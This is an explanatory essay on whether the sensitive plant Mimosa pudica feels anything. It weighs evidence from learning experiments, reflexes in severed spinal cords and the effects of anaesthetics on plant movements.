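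A plant might follow a three-day cycle by timing 72 hours rather than by keeping track of days. To test that, the researchers shortened each day to 20 hours, and the plants adjusted almost at once. The researchers then gave each three-day cycle a random day length between 10 and 32 hours. William & Mary, their university, reports that the pattern held for days of 12 to 24 hours and broke down outside that range. Vishton thinks the plants track the number of events. He says he uses the word "learn" "for lack of a better word".

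The random day lengths are good evidence against a fixed 72-hour clock. They are weaker evidence for counting, because a store that fills in the light and drains over time might also do the job, much as calcium does in the Venus flytrap. Suppose each day with light adds one unit to some reserve, such as starch, and half of the reserve disappears every day. Once the schedule has settled, the reserve before each day is

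- before the first day with light: 0.86
- before the second day with light: 1.43
- before the dark day: 1.71

A plant that moved more whenever its reserve was below 1.5 would seem to expect the light on the right days, without counting or predicting anything. Its reserve would still be highest before the dark day if the days became moderately longer or shorter.

This store would settle within two or three rounds, but the mimosas took about 15 days to change, so the simplest version of the explanation does not fit. A slower store, or a gradual shift in the plant's internal clock, might fit. Researchers could test for learning by switching trained plants to light every day. Plants that had learned a three-day pattern should go on moving less before every third day, at least for a while, whereas plants that depend on a store should lose the pattern as soon as the dark days end.

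## Why is a reflex not enough to show feeling?

Whether or not a mimosa learns, sceptics about plant feeling usually say that its leaf-closing is only a reflex. Their objection is an argument with three premises:

1. Humans and other animals make quick, protective responses to stimuli that they do not feel, and some of these responses change with repetition.
2. If organisms can make a kind of response without experience, a response of that kind does not by itself show experience.
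3. The mimosa's leaf-closing is a response of that kind.

If responses like leaf-closing can occur without feeling, then leaf-closing does not by itself show that the mimosa has experience. That inference is hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on whether such unfelt responses really occur. The best-known examples come from bodies with a severed spinal cord.

### Movement below the cut

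Human cases are the clearest because people can say what they feel. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, a review of five decades of research, that a spinal injury at chest height can leave someone paralysed and without sensation below the waist. Yet a paraplegic's foot pulls back when someone tickles the sole, as Klein (2016) notes in his lecture *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*. The reflex circuits in the cord below the injury still work, but the signal does not reach the brain. An uninjured person makes much the same movement and also feels the tickle.

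Researchers can cut an animal's spinal cord at a chosen place, often in the upper chest. The brain then keeps control of the front legs, but the hindquarters are connected only to the lower cord. A rat's tail still flicks away from heat after this operation.

The lower spinal cord can adjust movements even when it is cut off from the brain. Researchers in several laboratories placed cats with severed spinal cords on a treadmill and supported their upper bodies. At first the hind legs dragged, but after weeks of training they stepped again and kept pace when the treadmill changed speed. When an object touched the top of the paw, the leg bent if it was swinging forward and straightened if it was moving back. When the object kept appearing at the same point in the swing, the leg bent more strongly each time, and it kept bending strongly for several steps after the researchers removed the object.

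Even habituation, which researchers look for in the mimosa as a sign of learning, can occur in a severed spinal cord. *Habituation to pain* credits the first list of its features to Thompson and Spencer, who published it in 1966 and based it on work with cats whose spinal cords had been cut. When they repeatedly stimulated a hind leg, the reflex that bends the leg grew weaker. It recovered after a rest, and a strong stimulus briefly restored it. According to *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, specialists reviewed the list 40 years later and largely confirmed it, with minor amendments and one addition. Researchers now judge the mimosa by this revised list, the criteria of Rankin and colleagues. If a severed cord feels nothing, a mimosa could meet every criterion and feel nothing either.

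The cord and the plant do not match perfectly. In *A Neural-Functionalist Approach to Learning*, Grau and Joynes (2005) distinguish short-term habituation, which fades quickly, from long-term habituation, which can last for weeks. They think the cord has only the short-term form and that the long-term form may need more advanced parts of the nervous system. The mimosa's weaker response to cold water sometimes lasted more than a week, so the plant may do something a severed cord cannot. That difference is poor evidence of feeling, though, because a change can last due to where and how a tissue stores it, and the cord itself keeps other changes for a day or longer.

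### Learning in the severed cord

Pairing two stimuli can also change the cord's responses. Grau, Salinas and colleagues (1990) first showed this for responses to painful heat in *Associative Learning and Memory for an Antinociceptive Response in the Spinalized Rat*. They gave rats with severed spinal cords mild ten-second shocks to the hind legs. Shocks to one leg ended with a strong shock to the tail, which temporarily makes the tail slower to withdraw from heat, while shocks to the other leg came alone. The rats received 30 of each over an hour, then rested for another hour. The team then heated the tail and timed how long it took to flick away. The tail took longer to move during a shock to the leg that had been paired with the tail shock, and this difference faded with further testing, as conditioned responses normally do.

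Mallatt and colleagues call this sort of learning in the isolated cord the clearest demonstration that classical learning is not conscious. They rely on a 1996 follow-up by Joynes and Grau, which they take to show that the leg shock gained a new power to dull the tail's response. Joynes and Grau interpreted it differently. They found that a leg shock dulled the response before any training. It lost much of this effect through habituation when given alone 30 times, but kept it when given together with the tail shock. The pairing had apparently protected an existing effect from habituation instead of creating a new link.

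Two further tests supported Joynes and Grau's view that the cord was not forming a new link. A new link should have grown stronger with more pairings or with longer gaps between trials. When they gave the rats five times as many trials, the difference between the two legs disappeared because the response to the paired shock had now habituated too. The difference also disappeared with gaps five times as long, because the response to the unpaired shock hardly habituated.

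Learning researchers dispute whether this is classical conditioning. Grau and Joynes think it is, since the effect depends on the order and timing of two stimuli. Reilly and Schachtman (2005) object in their commentary, *Pavlovian Conditioning Requires Ruling Out Nonassociative Factors to Claim Conditioning Occurred*. Older experiments do not remove the doubt. Richard Thompson and his students paired a weak shock to one leg nerve with a strong shock to another, and the weak shock then bent the leg more. It had already bent the leg a little before training, so here too the pairing changed the strength of an existing response.

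The spinal cord therefore gives critics of plant consciousness less support than they suppose. If the cord feels nothing, it shows that the timing between stimuli can alter an unfelt response, but not that an unfelt system can link two previously unrelated stimuli. This matters little for the mimosa at present, because nobody has shown associative learning of any kind in its leaf-closing. If someone did, the rats would be a weaker precedent than Mallatt and colleagues suggest, and critics would need other examples.

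The spinal cord can also adjust a movement according to its consequences. Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998) showed this in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord* with pairs of rats. One rat in each pair, the "master", received a shock to a hind leg whenever that leg was extended. According to Mallatt and colleagues, a rod attached to the foot dipped into salt water when the leg drifted down, which completed a circuit. The other rat, the "yoked" one, received the same shocks at the same moments, whatever its leg was doing. The master rats held the leg up for longer and longer, and so received fewer shocks, while the yoked rats did not learn to keep theirs up. When the team delayed the shock by a tenth of a second after the leg moved, the master rats did not learn either.

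In a second test, the yoked rats could now avoid shocks by holding the leg up, but they failed to learn to do so. Intact animals show a similar failure after shocks they cannot control, which psychologists call learned helplessness. In later work, six minutes of uncontrollable shock blocked learning a day later in rats with a severed spinal cord, even in the opposite leg. A drug that blocks the body's opioid receptors temporarily reversed the effect, as it does in intact rats. The brain was not involved in these rats' failure to learn, though someone who saw the same behaviour in an intact animal would naturally say it had given up.

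Another experiment further weakens the case that this learning is a sign of feeling. After training rats for half an hour, researchers cut the nerve to the leg muscle in some and removed the part of the spinal cord that the learning depends on in others. The leg stayed up in both groups. When they applied curare, which blocks the chemical signal from nerve to muscle, the leg soon fell. Grau and colleagues conclude in their 2024 review that part of the memory lies where the nerve meets the muscle, outside the central nervous system.

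Mallatt and colleagues point out that the only response this training produces is holding a leg up longer, but that nobody has found even that much in a plant. Grau and Joynes themselves doubt that it meets the strict definition of operant learning, which requires that an animal can learn many different actions for many different rewards. The cord is therefore evidence only that narrow learning can occur without feeling. That is enough for the reflex argument, which only has to cover what a mimosa does.

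### Unfelt processing in an intact person

People with intact spinal cords also have reflexes they don't feel. The pupil narrows in bright light, which protects the retina, but the person notices only the brightness. *Dissociation between conscious and unconscious processes as a criterion for sentience* (Ivanchei, Coucke and Cleeremans, 2023) describes how psychologists study unconscious processes by comparing the effects of stimuli that are easy to see with the effects of stimuli too brief or faint to see consciously. The unseen stimuli often influence what people do, sometimes in the opposite direction to the seen ones.

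Researchers have also tried this method on rhesus macaques, which had to spot where a target appeared on a screen. A clearly visible cue to the location made the monkeys faster, while a cue too weak for them to perceive consciously made them slower. Ivanchei and colleagues take these opposite effects to be stronger evidence of consciousness than good performance alone, since an organism might perform well without awareness. They add that leading theories of consciousness all contrast it with unconscious processing.

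These cases are better evidence than the paraplegic's foot in one way: the person is awake and can report on neighbouring stimuli, so nobody has to guess what a detached part of the body might be experiencing. But they are less like the mimosa, because a brain does the unfelt processing. They show that even a creature that certainly has experience can respond to a stimulus without experiencing it.

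### What is left once the inference fails

Even if the mimosa's leaf-closing is a reflex and so not enough to show that the plant feels, the plant may still feel something. Feeling can accompany a reflex, as pain does when a person pulls back a burnt hand.

A small calculation shows the difference between losing evidence for a claim and gaining evidence against it. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds of a claim as follows:

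new odds = old odds × (probability of folding if the plant feels ÷ probability of folding if it does not)

Suppose someone puts the odds that a mimosa feels at 1 to 99 before learning that its leaves fold. If the leaves would fold equally reliably with or without feeling, the odds stay at 1 to 99. If folding were three times as likely in a plant that feels, the odds would rise to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. Folding would count against feeling only if it were less likely in a plant that feels, and the reflex argument gives no reason to think so. Someone who raised his estimate because the leaf seemed to flinch should return to his original estimate but go no lower.

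An electrical signal, a rise in calcium and a loss of water from cells in the pulvinus, the joint that moves the leaf, seem to be enough to make a mimosa leaf fold, though some details are missing. A mimosa that felt nothing would therefore fold almost every time it was touched. A mimosa that did feel could be only slightly more likely to fold, so the folding is at most weak evidence of feeling.

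A complete physical explanation of a response does not show that feeling is absent, in plants or in people. A physiologist might one day trace every step from a burnt finger to a scream through nerves and muscles. We could then explain the scream without mentioning pain, but the person would still be in pain. We have other grounds for believing that people feel pain, beginning with our own pain and the close similarity between our bodies and theirs. Any grounds for believing that the mimosa feels would also have to come from something other than the folding of its leaves.

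### The frog that wiped away the acid

Every conclusion drawn from severed spinal cords assumes that the cord feels nothing. Mallatt and colleagues acknowledge that they are adopting this dominant view. Draguhn and colleagues point out that surgeons may remove organs from brain-dead patients without anaesthesia, a practice that depends on a similar assumption. But nineteenth-century physiologists argued for decades about whether the cord feels, and Klein's lecture on the dispute explains why their experiments never settled it.

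In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger put acid on the thigh of a headless frog, and the frog wiped it away with a foot. He then amputated that foot and applied acid again. The frog usually used the other foot or rubbed its thigh against something nearby, instead of waving the stump about. It seemed to be choosing another way to remove the acid. Pflüger took purposeful behaviour to be a sign of consciousness, and he concluded that the spinal cord produces a consciousness of its own.

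The philosopher Rudolf Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system had learned such movements while the brain was still attached and now produced them automatically. But headless frogs also coped with problems they could hardly have met before. When an experimenter laid one on its back, held one leg straight up and put acid on that leg, the frog raised its other leg to the same odd position to wipe the acid off.

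Lotze's idea has since gained some support, although Klein calls it long discredited. Jonathan Wolpaw and his colleagues rewarded monkeys with fruit juice for strengthening or weakening a particular spinal reflex. After long training, Wolpaw cut the cord above the reflex circuit, and the change remained, so a brain can have a lasting effect on the cord. But the rats that learned to hold up a leg did so after their cords were cut, so earlier training by the brain cannot explain everything an isolated cord does.

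Researchers in Pflüger's day also disagreed about what headless frogs could do, until they recorded exactly where they had cut. A frog without its cerebral hemispheres still jumped and swam when prompted, and could hop round a barrier towards a window. With more of the brain gone, it lost its balance and then its ability to jump. In 1871 William Rutherford reported that, as Pflüger had found, a frog still switched feet to wipe off acid, even after he had cut its spinal cord below the whole brain.

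The remaining dispute was about how to interpret these facts. Pflüger's English ally George Henry Lewes argued that he could find any behaviour chosen as the sign of sensation in a headless frog, so one would have to grant sensation to headless frogs or give up the only evidence for it in intact ones. In one experiment, he cut a frog's spinal cord halfway down the back. When he irritated the front half, the front legs crawled and dragged the hind legs. When he put acid on the back half, the hind legs tried to crawl and the front legs lay still. Lewes said that if the stillness of the hind legs proved that they had lost their will, the stillness of the front legs proved the same about them. He concluded that each segment had its own centre of will.

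In 1874 the biologist T. H. Huxley granted that headless frogs seem to act with purpose, but concluded that such behavior does not prove consciousness. He also held that consciousness never influences the body, just as a steam whistle does not drive the locomotive. As evidence that consciousness depends on the brain, he pointed to people who lose it when the front of the brain is badly injured. Lewes replied that breathing stops when the medulla, at the base of the brain, is destroyed, yet nobody concludes that the medulla alone does the breathing. Likewise, a brain injury might end the brain's consciousness without affecting any in the spinal cord.

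Huxley admitted that logic could not refute the belief that a spinal cord is conscious but has no way to show it. He thought the belief absurd because nobody could ever observe such a consciousness. William James wrote in 1890 that arguments of this sort could "eat each other up to all eternity".

By the end of the century most physiologists had sided with Huxley. Klein argues that no experiment had persuaded them. They dropped the question because explaining movement by reflexes was proving so fruitful, and a Harvard textbook of 1911 stated that purposive movements need not be intended. Klein concludes that the rival positions were conventions about how to do research, not claims that could be true or false. That seems too strong. If a paraplegic's lower spinal cord were in pain when someone pricked the foot, that would be an important fact even if nobody could detect it. The success of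 reflex research shows only that physiologists can explain the movement without mentioning pain.

Nobody has proved that the spinal cord is unfeeling. A paraplegic's report of feeling nothing in the foot shows only that the person who speaks, and who depends on the brain, does not feel it. The case for saying that nothing else feels it either is mainly that this is the simpler explanation. The reflexes would be the only evidence for a second subject in the lower back, and they can be explained without one. The same reasoning applies to the pupil's reflex. Anyone who suspects a hidden experience there too will soon have to accept many separate subjects in each human body.

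A sceptic does not have to assume that animals produce responses like leaf-closing without experience. It is enough that these responses occur in cases where nobody has independent grounds for believing in experience. Anyone who infers feeling from the folding leaf needs such responses to be reliably felt, and the spinal cord is not clear evidence for this, because Pflüger and Huxley disagreed about whether it feels. This weaker claim does not show that the leaf-closing is unfelt, but the sceptic is only arguing that the response is not enough to show feeling.

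### Fixed or flexible, felt or unfelt

Some defenders of plant minds accept that the mimosa's folding is a reflex and look for feeling in how the plant modifies it. In *What a plant learns. The curious case of Mimosa pudica*, Gagliano and Marder (2019) compare leaf-closing to yawning, shivering, blinking and the knee-jerk, and then argue that the plant weighs lost light against danger and learns which touches to ignore. They are surprised that people still think plants respond only in "pre-programmed and automatic ways". They offer two possibilities, a preset mechanism or an agent that evaluates and decides.

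Their essay is about learning and intelligence, and it does not claim outright that the mimosa feels. Others use the same two options to argue for consciousness. Mallatt and colleagues say that Arthur Reber and František Baluška treat a cell's actions as either hardwired, like a robot's, or conscious, and object that ordinary cell physiology is adaptable enough to produce complicated behaviour without a rigid programme or a feeling.

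Social amoebas and human cancer cells can find their way through a maze to a source of attractive chemicals without needing to foresee the route, although it looks like planning ahead. Luke Tweedy and colleagues showed how in a 2020 experiment. The cells break down the attractant around them, so its concentration falls nearby and stays higher further along. Each cell moves towards the higher concentration and, by continuing to break down the chemical, keeps a gradient in front of it, even round corners.

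*Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* reports that habituation, a declining response to a repeated stimulus, does not need a nervous system. If so, habituation in a mimosa, though useful to the plant, gives no special reason to suspect experience.

Whether a response is flexible and whether it is felt are separate questions, and all four combinations seem possible:

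| | Unfelt, on the usual view | Felt |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | A rat's tail flicking away from heat below a severed cord | A sneeze |
| Adjustable | A cat stepping on a treadmill below a severed cord | Reaching round a vase for a cup |

A sneeze is automatic and hard to stop, but it is also vividly felt. People can usually feel themselves yawn and shiver too, and both are on Gagliano and Marder's list of reflexes. Critics who treat the matter as settled because leaf-closing is "only a reflex" make the same mistake as those who say that it is adjustable and must therefore involve a mind. Both infer whether the plant feels anything from whether its response is automatic.

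The philosopher Jonathan Birch makes a related point in a reply to Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo. Plants adapt their growth to their circumstances, and people naturally describe this as decision or choice. Animals also adapt as they develop, but biologists do not count that as evidence of sentience, because sentience results from an animal's development and does not guide it. Birch thinks the same standard should apply to plants. His argument is strongest against examples such as roots that grow round a stone. It applies less directly to the mimosa, because leaf-closing is a quick, reversible movement rather than a stage of growth. The stepping cats and the shocked rats are a better comparison for leaf-closing, because they too make rapid movements that change with repetition.

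### Is a plant like a severed cord?

A plant and a spinal cord cut off from the brain both respond to touch without a brain's involvement. By most behavioural measures, the cord does more. It can organise stepping, adjust it to an obstacle, and keep a leg raised to avoid a shock. Anyone who infers feeling from the mimosa's folding should therefore be at least as willing to infer it from the twitching foot of a paraplegic person, a conclusion that few people who feel sorry for a mimosa would be comfortable accepting. This argument extends Lewes's challenge to plants.

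A severed spinal cord also differs from a mimosa. The cord is a damaged part of an animal that used to feel its legs. Cutting it removes the signals from the brain that normally restrain it, so some of its reflexes become abnormally strong, and it may still carry traces of earlier learning that involved the brain. A mimosa is a complete, healthy organism whose leaf-closing works as natural selection shaped it.

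A person can feel their foot while the spinal cord is whole but not after it is severed, so the connection to the brain evidently matters. People conclude from this contrast that the severed cord is unfeeling. No such comparison is possible for the mimosa, so calling it unfeeling because it lacks a brain assumes that every kind of organism needs a brain to have experience. The severed cord shows only that, in a vertebrate, a part cut off from the brain contributes nothing to what the animal can report.

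Lewes's remark about breathing shows that one lineage may need an organ for a function that another performs without it. A frog stops breathing if its medulla is destroyed, yet plants take in oxygen all their lives without a medulla. But respiration can be measured directly in a leaf, whereas nobody knows what to measure for experience. The example therefore leaves open the possibility that plants feel without the organs animals need for feeling, but doesn't make it likely.

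Ivanchei and colleagues propose looking for the missing contrast within the plant, by comparing stimuli that have only local effects with stimuli that lead to a larger, coordinated movement. The mimosa seems well suited to this, since a light touch folds one finger of the leaf while a cut can fold the rest. But the comparison works in humans because people can say which stimuli they noticed, and in macaques because their results mirror the human ones. Nobody knows which of the mimosa's responses, if any, are felt. A difference between local and widespread folding would show that the plant has two kinds of signal, which biologists already know.

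The closest thing to a spinal preparation in a mimosa is a leaf cut from the plant, which still folds when touched, as it did in experiments by Hagihara and colleagues. A defender of plant feeling could say that the severed leaf feels the touch on its own, as Lewes said of the two halves of his frog, and accept that a mimosa may contain as many subjects as it has leaves. But someone who thinks experience belongs to the plant as a whole must accept that the severed leaf folds without feeling anything, and so that leaf-closing can happen without experience.

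## What does it show that anaesthetics stop the leaves closing?

A mimosa exposed to ether vapour no longer folds its leaves when touched, but it recovers some time after the vapour clears. A patient under ether also lies still, and feels nothing. Some plant scientists take this resemblance as a hint that plants also have some kind of awareness, which the drug removes. This evidence differs from the folding itself because it concerns what stops the response.

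### Ether under a bell jar

The dentist William Morton first demonstrated surgery under ether in public in Boston in October 1846, and within two years experimenters were trying anaesthetics on mimosas. Marcet's *On the Action of Chloroform on the Sensitive Plant (Mimosa Pudica)* describes putting one or two drops of chloroform on a leaf stalk. The chloroform first set off the response. The stalk drooped almost at once, the leaflets closed pair by pair, and leaves lower on the stem followed. The chloroform then suppressed the response, so that when the leaves reopened they barely reacted to touch, and they usually took some hours to recover.

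The French physiologist Claude Bernard put mimosas under a glass bell jar with a sponge soaked in ether. He kept them out of direct sunlight, because it strengthened the ether's effect and could kill them. After about 25 minutes the plants no longer reacted to touch, and they recovered fully in fresh air. His student Paul Bert noticed that the leaves kept up their daily opening and closing under ether, so the joints could still move.

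Bernard also found that cress seeds did not germinate in ether, but sprouted within a day of being taken out, even if they had been in it for four or five days. Water plants in ether stopped giving off oxygen but went on producing carbon dioxide, so photosynthesis had stopped and respiration had not. He published this work in 1878 in *Leçons sur les phénomènes de la vie* and concluded that the capacity to sense, and so to be anaesthetised, separates living things from dead matter.

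Bernard used "sensing" to mean the capacity of living matter to react, and his own work on animals shows that this can be very different from awareness. He described three stages as an animal took in more ether. It first lost consciousness while its vital functions continued. Then its senses and breathing failed. Finally its cells stopped reacting at all, and even the heart stopped. A mimosa that no longer folds might be in something like the last stage without ever having been conscious.

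### Doses and recovery

Modern experimenters have repeated Bernard's test with measured doses. Milne and Beamish, in *Inhalational and local anesthetics reduce tactile and thermal responses in mimosa pudica* (1999), gave four plants 4% halothane in oxygen and touched them with a metal rod every five minutes. The leaves reacted slowly after 15 minutes and not at all after 20, while four plants given only oxygen reacted normally.

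They also tried lidocaine, the local anaesthetic that dentists inject. Leaves sprayed with it stopped responding to a lit match after one minute. Of four plants left with their roots in a 2% solution for four hours, three stopped reacting and the fourth reacted slowly. Whole plants were back to normal the next day, though the team did not time their recovery. The groups were tiny, but others have since seen the same effects.

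Okazaki, Takai and Sato (1993), in *Immobilization of a sensitive plant, Mimosa pudica L., by volatile anesthetics*, measured the lowest concentration of each of five anaesthetic vapours that kept a mimosa still. They compared it with the standard human dose, which is the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. The two were closely related (r² = 0.946):

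mimosa dose = 5.8 × human dose + 0.01

Both doses are percentages of the gas. The human dose for halothane is about 0.75%, so the formula gives 5.8 × 0.75 + 0.01 ≈ 4.4% for a mimosa, close to the 4% that Milne and Beamish used. Drugs that are stronger in people are also stronger in mimosas, which might suggest that they do the same thing in both.

Yokawa, Kagenishi and colleagues revived the subject in 2018 with *Anaesthetics stop diverse plant organ movements, affect endocytic vesicle recycling*. They filmed mimosas, Venus flytraps, sundews and pea tendrils, and found that structurally dissimilar anaesthetics stopped the movements. The tendrils, which normally circle in search of a support, froze in a curled shape. ACSH's *General Anesthesia Works on Plants, Too* gives the dose as 15% ether for an hour, and reports that the flytraps responded again 15 minutes after the gas was removed. The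 mimosas took about seven hours to recover, according to ScienceAlert. Lidocaine applied to a mimosa's roots took about five hours to work, according to Scientific American's *Plants, Like People, Succumb to Anesthesia*.

### Where the signal stops

A leaf could stay open because the plant no longer detects the touch, because the signal fails on the way, or because the joint cannot move. Using electrodes, Yokawa and colleagues found that flytraps' action potentials vanished under ether and later returned. Andrej Pavlovič, one of the team, then led a 2020 study in which researchers stimulated the trigger hairs of flytraps under ether or wounded the plants. Botany One's *Anaesthetic blocks trap closure and wounding response in Venus flytraps* reports that the traps did not close and that ether blocked the signals normally leading to the defence hormone jasmonic acid, and so to digestion.

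Two years later, Sönke Scherzer and colleagues located the block more exactly in *Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap*. They bent one trigger hair every minute on flytraps whose cells glow when calcium rises in them. Before the ether, each touch sent a wave of calcium across the whole trap. After two minutes in about 15% ether, the wave reached only the area around the hairs. After four minutes, only the touched hair lit up, about as brightly as before. The wave reappeared about seven minutes after the team let in fresh air, and four minutes later it crossed the whole trap again.

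The hair therefore still detected the touch, but the signal could not leave it. The cells also still worked, since their resting voltage hardly changed while the action potential shrank and then disappeared. Scherzer and colleagues suspect that ether blocks a glutamate receptor-like channel, GLR3.6, at the base of the hair. Glutamate applied to a cut edge of the trap normally sets off a wave, but under ether it did nothing, even at four times the dose. This fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because ether might block a later step that touch and glutamate share. They propose putting the flytrap's channel into thale cress mutants that lack their own and testing those plants under ether.

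Pavlovič (2024), in *Touch, light, wounding*, reviews similar results in other plants. Calcium still rises in thale cress leaves when they are touched under ether. A wounded leaf still makes some jasmonic acid and switches on some defence genes, though only to about a quarter of the usual level, while the other leaves do not respond. Barley seedlings raised in the dark seem to detect light under ether but do not turn properly green. The newest study, *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2026), found that thale cress in ether does not bend towards light, because the growth hormone auxin no longer redistributes.

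In the mimosa itself, it is less clear where the block occurs. The 2024 study *Effect of the General Anaesthetic Ketamine on Electrical and Ca2+ Signal Propagation* points out that nobody had measured a mimosa's electrical signals under lidocaine, so the drug might stop either the signal or only the folding. This would be fairly easy to test with the mimosas that Hagihara's team engineered to glow. If the glow still travelled down the leaf while the leaflets stayed open, lidocaine would be acting on the joints.

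Pavlovič compares the anaesthetised plant to a patient whose skin cells probably still register the scalpel but cannot pass the signal on. The comparison is good up to a point, since ether stops the signal from arriving in both cases. But the patient's signal would have gone to the brain and caused pain, while the mimosa's would have gone to the motor cells of the pulvinus. Blocking the signal therefore doesn't show whether the mimosa would have felt it.

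### From a lost response to a lost mind

In *Anaesthetics and plants*, Baluška and Yokawa write that anaesthesia in humans brings a loss of awareness, "which could also be hypothesised to occur for plants". They offer this as a hypothesis, but others have used the results as an argument for plant consciousness. Set out in steps, it looks like this:

1. General anaesthetics take away consciousness in people.
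2. The same drugs take away plants' responses to touch.
3. So plants probably have something like consciousness, which the drugs take away.

The conclusion follows only if anaesthetics stop the plant responding by making it lose consciousness. If they can stop the response in some other way, the first two steps are true but don't support the third.

Draguhn and colleagues reply that anaesthetics can stop the leaves closing even if the plant experiences nothing. Anaesthetics alter membranes and many kinds of ion channel in organisms from bacteria to humans. They also disrupt microtubules, a cell's internal scaffolding, and in animals they interfere with the mitochondria that supply the cell's energy. A mimosa needs working ion channels to carry the signal and empty its motor cells, so any drug that disturbs those channels can keep the leaf open.

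The effect on consciousness depends on what these changes do in a brain. Anaesthetics strengthen the receptors that quieten neurons, weaken those that excite them and reduce the release of transmitters. Brain regions stop coordinating their activity rather than simply going silent, and Draguhn and colleagues attribute unconsciousness to this loss of coordination. Plants have no networks of neurons to disrupt. Even the receptor for GABA, the main target of many anaesthetics in people, is a different protein in plants, and nobody has shown that the drugs bind to it. Draguhn and colleagues add that nobody would conclude a plant had been depressed because it reacted chemically to an antidepressant.

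This reply defeats the inference, but two parts of it go further than the evidence. Draguhn and colleagues wrote in 2020 that anaesthetics would inevitably shut down the cell's functions, but in later flytrap experiments ether stopped the travelling signal while leaving touch detection and the resting voltage intact. If GLR3.6 turns out to be the target, the resemblance to animals will be closer than they acknowledged, because glutamate receptors also pass signals between neurons, but it would still only be a resemblance in how signals are sent.

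Some researchers conclude that plants have no consciousness for the drugs to remove. They base this on the view that consciousness needs a brain. The anaesthetic experiments do not bear on that view, because ether would keep the leaves open whether or not the plant could feel touch.

Baluška and Yokawa answer that the breadth of the drugs' effects is no reason to exclude plants from anaesthesia research. They are right, and Yokawa and colleagues recommend plants as a test system for human anaesthetics. But a plant need not be conscious to be useful for studying how ether acts on a channel. Pavlovič, Baluška and their co-authors on the 2020 flytrap study said they were not claiming that plants feel pain.

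Part of the confusion comes from the word "anaesthesia", which is Greek for being without feeling. Some biologists now define it more widely, as a state in which an organism neither takes in stimuli from its environment nor responds to them. By that definition a mimosa in ether is anaesthetised, whether or not it ever felt anything.

### Drugs that do not match

The argument also has trouble with individual drugs, because the ones that make people unconscious are not always the ones that stop plants responding.

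| Drug | Usual effect in people | Effect in plants |
|---|---|---|
| Diethyl ether | Unconsciousness | Mimosa stops folding, flytrap stops closing |
| Ketamine | Unconsciousness | Flytrap still closes; signals in thale cress weaken but still spread |
| Lidocaine | Local numbness in a patient who stays awake | Mimosa stops folding, flytrap still closes |

The loss of a plant's touch response under an anaesthetic is weak evidence that the plant has lost consciousness, because the same drugs can affect plant responses and human consciousness differently. Lidocaine stops a mimosa's leaves closing but leaves a dental patient awake. Ketamine can make a surgical patient unconscious, yet a flytrap treated with it still responds to touch.

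A defender could answer that ketamine does not bind well to the plant's proteins, which is probably true. In people it binds to a glutamate receptor with the help of two amino acids that the plant versions of the receptor lack. Lidocaine must also act on something other than its usual target in the mimosa, since plants do not have the voltage-gated sodium channels that it blocks in nerves. But a defender who gives this explanation agrees with the critics that a drug's effect depends on which proteins an organism has.

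### An enzyme in a test tube

The close match between human and mimosa doses looks harder to dismiss. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in fat, the stronger it is. Pavlovič recounts that in 1984 Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb found the same pattern in a fat-free preparation of firefly luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. Drugs that were stronger anaesthetics in people also inhibited the enzyme more strongly. Franks and Lieb proposed that these drugs fit into the water-repelling pockets that many proteins have.

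Nobody thinks that a dissolved enzyme loses awareness when it stops glowing, yet it shows the same relation between doses as people do. The same relation in mimosas is therefore no evidence of awareness. Bacteria would be a less convincing parallel than the enzyme, because Baluška and the psychologist Arthur Reber believe that every living cell is conscious, though they do not extend this to a protein in a test tube.

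The human dose in Okazaki's formula also measures movement, not awareness. In the 1990s, anaesthetists found that rats whose spinal cords had been cut off from the brain needed about the same concentration of isoflurane to stop moving as intact rats did, because the drug was acting on the cord. So the formula relates the folding of a mimosa to a reflex that does not need the brain, and that kind of response does not show feeling.

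With modern vapours, people usually lose awareness at roughly a third of the dose that stops them moving. By Okazaki's formula, a mimosa would need about 5.8 times the dose that stops people moving, or about 17 times the dose that makes them unconscious. The vapour may not have fully soaked into the leaves during the tests, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, a dose that high is closer to Bernard's third stage, when cells fail, than to the light ether sleep of his first.

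Pecere likens the plant experiments to those that researchers have used to argue that fish are sentient. But the most telling evidence from animals is that some will seek out a painkiller when injured, and not just lie still when given one.

### Do plants make their own painkillers?

Baluška has also pointed out that plants produce anaesthetics when they are under stress, and suggested that they might do so to relieve their own pain. His main examples are ethylene and divinyl ether, both of which surgeons once used. Reber and Baluška later asked why a species that feels no pain would be sensitive to painkillers. But the luciferase experiment shows that sensitivity to these drugs needs only a suitable protein.

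Draguhn and colleagues grant that self-anaesthesia may deserve experiments, but they doubt that it happens. Ethylene, the proposed anaesthetic, is a hormone that plants make when they are wounded, cold or short of water. They also make it throughout their lives to control growth, ripening and ageing, when there would be no pain to relieve.

The amounts of ethylene also differ by nearly a millionfold. Surgeons gave it as roughly 80% of the gas a patient breathed, whereas plants respond to it as a hormone at about one part per million or less. A plant that detects its own ethylene is therefore not anaesthetising itself as a surgeon would anaesthetise a patient.

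The case for divinyl ether is weaker still and rests partly on a shared name. The anaesthetic is a small, volatile molecule with four carbon atoms, whereas plants respond to infection by making fatty acids with 18 carbon atoms that contain a divinyl ether group. Draguhn and colleagues link these fatty acids to disease resistance.

Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, reject the idea that plants anaesthetise themselves. Plants make many drugs that act on animals, such as cocaine, nicotine and morphine, but keep them sealed in compartments or special cells. When an animal bites through, the drugs escape and deter or sedate it. Cell walls and plugged pores protect the neighbouring living cells, so on this account the plant does not drug itself.

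That is a good explanation for morphine, but not for ethylene, a gas that passes easily from cell to cell. Robinson and colleagues also explain that plants react to anaesthetics because they share many of the same targets with animals, but soon afterwards say that plants lack the targets through which anaesthetics would relieve pain. They must mean that plants lack the nervous system in which blocking those targets brings relief, which returns to the disputed question of whether feeling requires a nervous system.

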